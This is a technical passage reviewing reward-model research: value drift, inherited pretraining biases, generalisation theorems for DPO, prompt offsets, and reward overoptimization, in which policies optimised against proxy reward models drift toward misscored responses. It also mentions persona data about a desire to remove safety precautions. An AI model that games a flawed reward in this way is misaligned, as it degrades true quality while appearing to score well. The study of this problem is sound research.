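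Ordinary preference data may contain few labels of this kind. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) classified the stances that responses take on topics such as immigration and abortion. It found that chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differed mostly in style and only slightly in stance. Policies trained on these datasets usually changed their stances little, although one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27.

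Bhatia and colleagues then wrote pairs of responses that took opposite sides. When the supportive responses were chosen, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53. PPO, which uses an explicit reward model, hardly changed the policy even with these pairs. They attribute this to the KL penalty, so we can't tell from the policy's stance what the reward model had learned.

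Labels about one value can also affect other values, to the extent that the network represents them similarly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' activations before training predicted these changes with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between their written descriptions. This supports the idea that preferences spread between topics through shared representations, although most of the variation remains unexplained and the trained models were policies rather than reward models.

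Values that lie close together in Olmo models also tend to lie close together in Qwen models, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.90 between the two families. If reward models share these patterns, a label about one value would affect neighbouring values in much the same way in every model, and averaging across models couldn't remove the resulting errors.

Implicit reward models have a further reason to keep their starting preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO on an even mix of two groups' opinions left policies close to their initial preferences, and that undoing stronger initial preferences took a larger majority of opposing opinions. The DPO formula suggests why. If labels on a pair of answers split evenly, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, which in DPO means that the policy's odds between the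 answers equal the reference model's. The same labels would teach an explicit model to score the two answers equally, so the result doesn't show that explicit models keep their biases when the data address them.

### Pretraining and later tuning

The starting network also carries the effects of any tuning between pretraining and reward modelling. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama model on two sets of example responses. Tuning on one set raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and tuning on the other raised it by 0.01. Christian and colleagues also found the agency and communion difference in models that had only been pretrained, so later tuning can't be its only source. But instruction tuning may have strengthened or weakened it before reward modelling began.

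Tuning a language model after pretraining affects the accuracy of reward models built from it. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same comparisons. Those built from the purely pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9% on RewardBench, while those built from a version first tuned on example responses scored 84.2%. Most of that gain came from safety and difficult chat questions, and accuracy on ordinary chat rose by less than two points. Across language models of similar size, the best choice beat the Llama default by 3% to 14%.

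Reward models also tend to score text from their own base model higher. *RewardBench 2* tested reward models on 977 prompts with responses from eight language models. Reward models based on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The pattern held when *RewardBench 2* separated the reward models by training data, so the labels alone don't explain it.

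### Were the models undertrained?

The reward models may have kept their differences because training stopped too soon. Christian and colleagues trained only small added matrices for two epochs, and the difference between Llama and Gemma was still shrinking as the amount of data grew. More data also meant more training steps. At a batch size of 16, two epochs take about 1,600 steps with 13,000 comparisons and about 13,000 steps with 106,000. The effect of the larger dataset could therefore come from the extra steps.

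The Skywork runs count against undertraining as the explanation. The difference stopped narrowing before the end of the first pass, which took about 4,800 steps, and a second pass over the same comparisons didn't close it. The Qwen results are also hard to explain by undertraining alone, since more steps didn't improve them. But the models were still changing in other ways. After 4,000 steps, the Llama-based model ordered about one in eight pairs of tokens differently than in its final ranking.

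*RewardBench 2* provides indirect evidence from a wider range of training settings. It trained 120 reward models, varying the learning rate and using one to three epochs, and reported the best model for each combination of base model and data. With Skywork data, the best Qwen-based model scored 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 66.7% for the best model based on Llama 8B Instruct and 60.7% for the best based on Tulu 8B. Poor settings for one base model are unlikely to explain differences this large. However, these scores measure ability rather than bias, and three epochs may still be too few to remove a bias.

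Training on 13,000 comparisons for about 16 epochs would take as many steps as training on 106,000 for two. If the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank equally in both cases, the cause would be the number of steps. If it shrank only with the larger dataset, the cause would be the additional comparisons.

### What an exact fit would change

Neither *Helping or Herding?* nor the study of inherited values shows that its reward models fit their preference data exactly. Eisenstein and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation performance and report no training accuracy. Christian and colleagues report neither training accuracy nor training loss. Both papers' results show that pretraining still influences reward models after ordinary amounts of training, but not which exact fit each pretrained network would eventually reach.

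An exact fit would make all the models agree on the order of every training pair, but not necessarily on the order of "Love" and "Freedom". In the example with networks A and B, the disagreement remains after an exact fit and grows under the logistic loss. That example assumes fixed representations. When training updates the whole network, the representations could move closer together or further apart, and no theorem for standard reward models shows which will happen.

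Researchers could test this directly by training Llama-based and Gemma-based models to a nearly exact fit, as Razin and colleagues did with explicit models on UltraFeedback, and using several seeds for each. They could then use the agency and communion word lists to measure how much of the difference remained.

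## Scores on prompts the model has never seen

Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed can be equally accurate and still disagree about new responses, so an exact fit to the training comparisons doesn't determine how a model will score responses to a new prompt. Some theorems give guarantees for new prompts, but they assume that the new prompts closely resemble the training prompts or that all scores stay within fixed limits.

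### How training on one prompt changes the gap on another

Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analysed DPO after a limited number of gradient steps. In their main setting, each response is a single token, the hidden state h of each prompt stays fixed, and training changes only the output layer. The score gap on any comparison, old or new, then changes at a rate proportional to

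(β²/N) · Σᵢ (1 − σ(Δᵢ)) · mᵢ · ⟨hᵢ, h⟩,

where the sum runs over the N training comparisons and Δᵢ is the current gap on comparison i. The factor mᵢ measures how far the responses match. It is 2 if both comparisons have the same chosen and the same rejected response, −2 if the two are reversed, and 0 if they have no response in common. The inner product measures how similar the two prompts are.

Im and Li take their examples from Anthropic's persona dataset, in which a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it would say a given statement. If training rewards "yes" for a statement about avoiding risk, the score of "yes" also rises relative to "no" for a new statement about wanting stable investments, because the two statements have similar hidden states. If the new statement's hidden state were perpendicular to all the training ones, the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores would not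 change.

### A guarantee for prompts in tight clusters

To turn this formula into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the prompts form K pairs of clusters, one pair for each human value. For risk aversion, one cluster contains statements that express it and the other contains statements that oppose it. The training set has Q prompts from each cluster, or 2KQ in total. The main conditions are:

- All prompts share a common component. Each value adds its own direction of length 1, which points one way for one cluster and the opposite way for the other. Directions for different values are perpendicular.
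- All prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected responses.
- Prompts vary around their cluster's centre with a standard deviation of at most 1/(32√Q) in each dimension, and there are at most 5Q dimensions.
- New prompts come from the same clusters.

The third condition is strict. A typical prompt lies within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the centres of two opposing clusters are 2 apart, so a new prompt is almost a copy of many training prompts.

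Im and Li prove that, at a specific early point in training, DPO ranks every training comparison correctly, with all gaps between 0.027 and 1.10. This is an exact fit with a loss of 0.29 to 0.68 per comparison, nowhere near zero. At the same point, the chance of misranking a new comparison is at most

2KQ² · e^(−Q/45).

With ten values, this falls below 5% at about 880 prompts per cluster. With 1,000 values, it takes about 1,110 prompts per cluster. The number needed per value grows only with the logarithm of K, but every value needs its own examples, so the training set grows from about 17,600 comparisons to 2.2 million.

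These numbers overstate the theorem's guarantee. The error bound holds with probability at least 1 − 8KQ^(9/4) · exp(−min(c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256)), where c is an unspecified constant. With ten values, this expression is negative until Q is at least 160,000, so in this simplified form the theorem guarantees nothing at Q = 880. Keeping the probability high as K grows also requires Q to grow like (log K)², which is slow but still faster than the paper's log K.

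A correct ranking may also change the policy very little. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 59,000, but a gap of 0.027 multiplies them by only 1.3.

The experiments support the description of the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, statements from different personas shared a large common component, and the personas were nearly perpendicular once that component was subtracted. Im and Li also ran DPO on 1 to 16 personas. With more personas, the gaps grew more slowly on both training and new prompts, whether they trained the last layer or the whole network. The formula predicts this because each persona makes up a smaller share of the average loss. But Im and Li compared the runs at equal numbers of training steps, so the results don't show how many examples each value needs.

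### Wrong labels early in training

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) extends the analysis to noisy labels and to the squared and hinge losses. In one noise model, each label flips with probability ε. In the other, labels are random draws that depend on the true score gap, so close calls are noisier. The theory covers a single behaviour, with two clusters of hidden states on a sphere.

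They prove that, early in training, the error on clean new comparisons is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. The result allows noise rates that approach 50% as the dataset grows, provided the clusters point in sufficiently different directions. With 4,096 dimensions and γ = 1, the exponent is −273. With 512 dimensions and γ = 1/8, it is only −0.75, and the bound is of little use.

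Wrong labels do little harm here because the model has not yet fitted them. At the start of training, every comparison changes the model by about the same amount, so a flipped label cancels a correct label on a similar prompt. With 30% of labels flipped, the net change is still in the right direction and 40% as large as it would be if every label were correct. A model that ranks responses to nearly all new prompts correctly must also disagree with most of the wrong labels in its training data. The guarantee therefore applies to a model before it fits that data exactly.

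Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviours while flipping up to half the labels. The behaviours were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. The average hidden states of positive and negative statements were 5.1 apart for the first behaviour and 18.3 apart for the second, and accuracy on the second held up at higher noise rates.

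The results also depended on the pretrained network. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both behaviours further and was the most robust to noise, while a smaller Llama model separated them least and was the least robust.

### Guarantees that need bounded scores

A correct ranking doesn't make the scores themselves accurate. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error in the scores. They fit a network by maximum likelihood to N comparisons among a fixed list of responses. The true reward must have a finite range and vary smoothly with the input. Up to logarithmic factors and a term for statistical confidence, the average squared error on new prompts is then at most proportional to

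κ₀/(κ₂ · κ_Λ) · N^(−s/(d + 2s)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and s measures how smooth the reward is. The constant κ₀ is the largest loss that one comparison can have, κ₂ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and κ_Λ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. The table gives the first two for the logistic loss when every gap lies between −c and c.

| Largest gap, c | Largest loss, κ₀ | Smallest curvature, κ₂ | κ₀/κ₂ |
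|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.197 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.0066 | 753 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.000045 | 220,000 |

An exact fit with unbounded scores invalidates two steps of the proof. One step uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the average training loss is close to the expected loss on new comparisons. The inequality requires a limit on the loss of any single comparison, but a model with unlimited gaps between scores can have almost no training loss and an arbitrarily large loss on a new pair that it misranks.

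The other step bounds the error in the scores by dividing the excess loss by the curvature. But widening a gap between two scores from 10 to 20 lowers the loss by only 0.00005, so two models with nearly the same loss can have very different scores. As the gaps grow, the curvature approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

Luo and colleagues assume a finite range only for the true reward, but both steps apply that limit to the fitted network too. Their networks have weights between −1 and 1, but with more than 60 layers they can still produce enormous scores, so a developer would have to limit the scores directly.

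Real reward models are far from meeting the other conditions. When each response appears in only one comparison, κ_Λ is zero. The theorem also requires the number of weights to grow no faster than about √N, whereas reward models often have billions of weights and are trained on about a hundred thousand comparisons. In high dimensions, the bound shrinks very slowly as data is added. With s = 2, a thousand times more data cuts the main factor by 63% in 10 dimensions but by only 0.3% in 4,096.

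*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (2025) has a similar limitation because it bounds the expected loss under a condition that holds when the reward is bounded. A bound on ranking errors avoids the problem of unlimited loss, since each comparison counts as either 0 or 1. *VRM* (2026) derives such a bound for a reward model with latent variables, but it doesn't limit the size of the gaps between scores.

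Large gaps on the training data don't ensure accuracy on new prompts either. Pukdee and colleagues measured the gaps and how well each training set covered the comparisons in an UltraFeedback test set. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety-focused dataset, produced fairly large gaps but covered the test set poorly. Models trained on them did worse than a model trained on SHP, a third preference dataset.

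### The same responses under different prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models change their ranking of responses when the prompt asks for something different. In most benchmarks, one response counts as better than another for everyone.

The new prompts are based on existing prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each existing prompt, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four and wrote four new prompts, each suited to one response. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

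This produced 1,097 sets, each with four responses and twelve prompts. Language models checked the quality of the sets, and Zhou and Li inspected 20% by hand. The table shows how often several models with about 8 billion parameters ranked the intended response above one alternative, and how often they ranked it above all three.

| Model | Above one alternative | Above all three |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
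| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% |

The fixed ranking in the last row gets exactly half of the pairs right by design, because each response is the right answer to one of the four groups of prompts. The implicit Tulu model scores close to this, and its explicit counterpart scores higher, as in the earlier comparisons on unfamiliar data.

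Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings of a prompt. The five explicit models in the table did so 49% to 60% of the time, with the most accurate at 58%. Two DPO models scored 56% and 59% despite their poor accuracy. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, so high consistency is a good sign only when accuracy is also high. A language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the responses directly, was nearly as accurate as the best explicit model but was consistent only 16% of the time.

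Ordinary preference data may not teach a reward model to use the prompt. If each response appears with only one prompt, the model can often fit the labels from the responses alone. Labels that reverse when the prompt changes would prevent this. Zhou and Li tested finished public models, so their results don't show whether any model had fit its preference data exactly. Their prompts and responses are also synthetic and vary mainly in style, so real users' preferences could give different results.

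### When the prompt offset matters

All these accuracies compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't reveal the prompt offset, which cancels in every score gap.

Training doesn't control the offset either. If an explicit model's output layer has a constant term, it cancels in every comparison, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value. Offsets that vary between prompts are a side effect of the weights learned from gaps between answers. In the earlier quality-and-length example, gradient descent learned weights of 0.2 for quality and 0.4 for length. An excellent short answer with quality 5 and length 1 scores 1.4, while a poor essay with quality 1 and length 10 scores 4.2. Answers to prompts that call for essays therefore get higher scores regardless of quality.

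In an implicit model, the offset follows from probabilities adding up to one. For every prompt, exp(score/β) averages 1 over the reference model's responses. So unless the policy is identical to the reference model, some response scores above zero, even if every response to that prompt is bad. Luo and colleagues fix the offset by convention, requiring the scores for each prompt to sum to zero.

The offset has no effect when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, but it matters in other uses:

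- **Thresholds.** A rule that blocks any response scoring below 0 will be too strict on some prompts and too lenient on others.
- **Filtering.** In the first section's table, the shifted function gave the rejected response B a score of 99 and the chosen response C a score of 1. Keeping the top half of all four responses would keep B and discard C.
- **Comparisons across prompts.** A higher average score on English prompts than on French ones may reflect only different offsets.

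Subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt removes the offset but hides whether all the responses were bad. A meaningful score threshold requires other labels, such as absolute ratings or comparisons between responses to different prompts.

RMGAP's paraphrases could help measure the problem. A researcher could average the four responses' scores under each phrasing and see how much the average changes. The consistency measure doesn't detect this change if all four scores move together, because the ranking stays the same.

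### Reweighting comparisons to weaken surface cues

Surface features such as length and formatting can also change how a reward model ranks responses to a single new prompt. The benchmark RM-Bench tests this with correct and incorrect responses written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs.

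In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 Skywork comparisons. It ranked 87.6% of Easy pairs correctly but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. They then estimated how each training comparison contributed to this difference, reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model, a method called patterning.

The method first samples many slightly different versions of the trained network, all of which still fit the training data well. For each version, it records the loss on every training comparison and on each part of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of an RM-Bench loss to a training comparison is

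χ = −Cov(RM-Bench loss, loss on that comparison − average training loss),

where the covariance is taken across the sampled versions. If versions that fit a comparison well also tend to do well on Hard pairs, giving that comparison more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Wang and colleagues then set a target of raising the Easy loss and lowering the Normal and Hard losses. They solved for the smallest change in the weights that should achieve this and scaled it up. When a comparison's weight became negative, they swapped its chosen and rejected responses. A second target treated five kinds of prompt separately, giving fifteen losses instead of three. The table shows average accuracy over five seeds.

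| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-loss target raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14.2 points but lowered it on Easy pairs by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. The reward model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Neither benchmark is a fully independent check, because both the target and the main test came from RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

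As a side effect, patterning lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on safe questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting those weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and left the Hard improvement intact.

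The weights transferred well within one model family. Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights saves a lot of computation, since estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Patterning might be much less effective on a model trained to an exact fit. As with NormBT, positive weights wouldn't change the limiting direction of gradient descent on frozen representations, but swapped labels would. Patterning swapped 5.3% of the labels for the three-loss target and 18.1% for the fifteen-loss target. Retraining once with only the swaps and once with only the positive weights would show how much each contributes and whether the effect of the weights fades as the model approaches an exact fit.

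## Training a policy against an exactly fitted reward model

A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which an exact fit doesn't determine. The optimal policy is found by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and normalizing the results. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β.

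Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in 10,000 samples, and annotators never compared it with anything. The reward model happens to score it 3 points above every other response. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(6), or about 400, and its probability rises to about 4%. If every score doubles, the factor becomes exp(12), or about 163,000, and the probability rises to 94%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model increases from 0.2 to 8.5 nats.

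Longer training can widen the gaps between scores without any new data. On separable data, the weights of a linear reward model eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles every gap. If the developer keeps the same β, this roughly halves the penalty relative to the reward.

Developers can remove this effect by dividing the scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses, or by adjusting β until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. Either way, the original and doubled scores give the same policy. But neither method corrects the ranking, so the unjudged response still has the highest score, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will still concentrate on it.

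The scale has no effect on best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The unjudged response is kept whenever it is sampled, which happens 0.6% of the time with 64 samples and 63% of the time with 10,000. Because only the ranking matters, if true quality falls as n grows, the reward model must be ranking responses wrongly.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

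In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how true quality changes as optimization continues. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model, and labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

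Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas described the average change in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. (The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

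The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well.

The constant b fell steadily as proxies got larger, so gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

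At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it affected the gold score much as stopping training earlier would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

Without a KL penalty, multiplying all the scores by a constant only scales the policy's gradient, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels that change. Inflated scores therefore explain little of the decline under PPO and none of it under best-of-n. The decline happened mainly because the proxies gave their highest scores to the wrong responses.

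One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, an answer about a pothole scored highest, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

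### Did the proxies fit their data exactly?

Gao and colleagues report no training loss or training accuracy. Their labels all came from one scoring function, so they contained no cycles or contradictions, and a large enough network could have fitted them exactly.

The validation losses suggest that at least the proxies with little data didn't memorize their comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Memorization would probably have pushed the loss above 0.693, as in the coin-flip experiment. The three extra epochs also didn't change the gold score after optimization, whereas one epoch on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the validation loss to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold score.

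Overoptimization therefore doesn't seem to require an exact fit. The proxy reward models in the main experiments were trained on 90,000 comparisons, and how closely they fit this data is unknown.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the main results with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Larger proxies and more data again gave higher gold scores. But under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the researchers had trouble observing overoptimization unless they flipped 25% of the labels.

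These proxies were trained for five epochs, so they had more opportunity to memorize wrong labels than most reward models have. But the paper reports only their validation accuracy, which was between 60% and 75%, and not their training accuracy. The flipped labels could have harmed the proxies because the proxies memorized them, or because the proxies learned less about quality from noisy data.

In the comparison of five proxies described earlier, the one with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses didn't. All five had trained on the same clean labels and differed only in random seed. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust.

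A likely reason is that validation loss averages over ordinary responses, whereas best-of-n selects the one response out of 12,500 that the proxy scores highest. A proxy can be slightly worse on typical pairs and still make fewer serious errors among the responses it scores highest. Five proxies are too few to show how often this happens.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also tested three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

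- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five models score response A at 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and all score response B at 1.5. A has the higher mean, 2, because one model scores it at 6, but B has the higher minimum. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance lowers A to −0.2 and leaves B at 1.5, so B ranks higher under that rule too.

An ensemble with a variance penalty is sensitive to the scale of the scores. With λ = 0.1, A beats B by 1.56 to 1.5. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, and B beats A by 3 to 2.24. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble is instead sensitive to prompt offsets. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', its scores alone determine the ranking for that prompt. Researchers can avoid this by first centring each model's scores within each prompt.

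With best-of-n and ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies, taking the mean, taking the minimum, and penalizing variance each raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy. With 25% of labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented any decline in gold score, but the mean still overoptimized when labels were noisy. Best-of-n ignores the scale of the rewards, so the ensembles must have ranked responses better.

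Under PPO, taking the minimum reward across proxies or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single proxy, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

With noisy labels, PPO against the mean reward of the five models increased the variance between their rewards about 2.5-fold, compared with 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. All five models were trained on the same comparisons, so their disagreement partly reflects what those comparisons did not determine. A policy trained on the mean moved towards responses on which the models disagreed.

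### Keeping the network's ability to write text

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* uses a single reward model instead. The paper argues that a new, randomly initialized scoring layer distorts the pretrained hidden states during training. To limit the distortion, it keeps the language model's original output layer and trains both layers together:

loss = (1 − w) · preference loss + w · text-generation loss.

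Here w sets the balance between the two losses. The simplest version of the text-generation loss, which makes the chosen responses more probable, was the most reliable.

The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They then measured the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on two datasets not used in training.

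| Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new scoring layers only | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Text-generation loss added | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

Freezing the network gave the lowest accuracy, so the benefit comes from limiting changes to the hidden states rather than preventing them. With 400,000 comparisons, the text-generation loss still added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on Unified-Feedback itself.

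The policy experiments used 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, responses chosen by a 7-billion-parameter reward model regularized with the text-generation loss reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary loss. Under PPO, gold scores began falling early with the ordinary reward models, but rose along with the proxy score with the regularized ones. With 25% of labels flipped, the regularized model still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a significant decline.

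The best-of-n result again points to a better ranking rather than a change of scale. The added loss doesn't limit the weights of the scoring layer, so if the hidden states separate the training data, that layer can keep widening the gaps between scores. The method therefore changes the scoring function that training approaches, but it doesn't bound the scores.

### Where the scores grow, and a penalty on their average

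An explicit reward model's score is the length of its final weight vector times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them, so the gaps between scores can grow through changes in the weights or the hidden states. In the models studied in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the weight vector's length stayed near its starting value of about 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew and varied more and more between pairs. In a linear model on frozen hidden states, the gaps can grow only through the weights.

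They argue that this spread in hidden-state lengths is the main cause of overoptimization. They use that term to mean that the reward model itself gets more accurate on familiar responses but not on unfamiliar ones, which is closer to overfitting than to the decline Gao and colleagues measured in policies.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each batch:

λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

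Hong and colleagues say that the penalty moves extreme scores toward zero, and they give a gradient for each score that is proportional to the score itself. That gradient doesn't follow from the penalty. The penalty depends only on the batch average, so its gradient is the same for every score in the batch. The penalty is zero for a batch with chosen scores of 10 and rejected scores of −10, just as it is for one with scores of 1 and −1.

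The penalty constrains the prompt offsets. Each comparison has a pair average, which is the mean of its chosen and rejected scores. Over random batches of B comparisons, the expected penalty is λ times the sum of the squared overall average score and 1/B times the variance of the pair averages. The penalty can affect the gaps between chosen and rejected scores only indirectly, through the network weights that all scores share.

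The penalty did have measurable benefits. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback comparisons relabelled by ArmoRM, a public reward model used as the gold model. They then measured agreement with ArmoRM on new prompts, using responses from language models that hadn't supplied any training responses. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty raised τ from 0.587 to 0.611 for a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B but made almost no difference for one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A loss that also drove each chosen score up and each rejected score down did worse than the ordinary loss on all four models with full results, which is consistent with the idea that large scores do harm.

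The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the Qwen2.5-3B reward models with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. The gold score levelled off halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. Both runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.05, so a difference in scale between the two reward models' scores may have contributed to this result, a possibility that best-of-n would have ruled out.

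At 8 billion parameters, the penalty with λ = 0.01 raised the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. This resembles the effect of patterning, which also made a reward model rely less on style.

A policy trained against a reward model with λ = 0.001 wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained against the ordinary model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. The 7% increase that Hong and colleagues describe is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points.

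These results don't show how the three remedies rank, because the papers used different gold models and measured improvement differently. Only *Regularizing Hidden States* compares remedies directly. In its policy experiments, the text-generation loss did better than an ensemble of three models and required training only one. None of the papers shows that its remedy works by preventing an exact fit.

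### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model with low error on its training distribution can still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with at most that error to lead to high regret, meaning that the policy's true reward falls far below the best available. A small enough error does guarantee low regret, but how small it must be depends on the data distribution. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

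The formula for the policy shows why. Suppose one response is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and all the others have a true reward of 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but scores the worthless one β log(1/p) points higher than them, where p is its probability under the reference model. The policy then gives the worthless response a probability of about half, so its average true reward is about 0.5 instead of the maximum of 1.

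| Probability under the reference model | Score above the rest, with β = 0.5 | Average error of the reward model | Share of true reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.0006 | half |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.2 | 0.0000001 | half |

An error on a rarer response adds less to the average error, so the average can be arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the loss. Annotators would also almost never see such a rare response in a comparison, so a reward model could make this error and still fit all its training data exactly.

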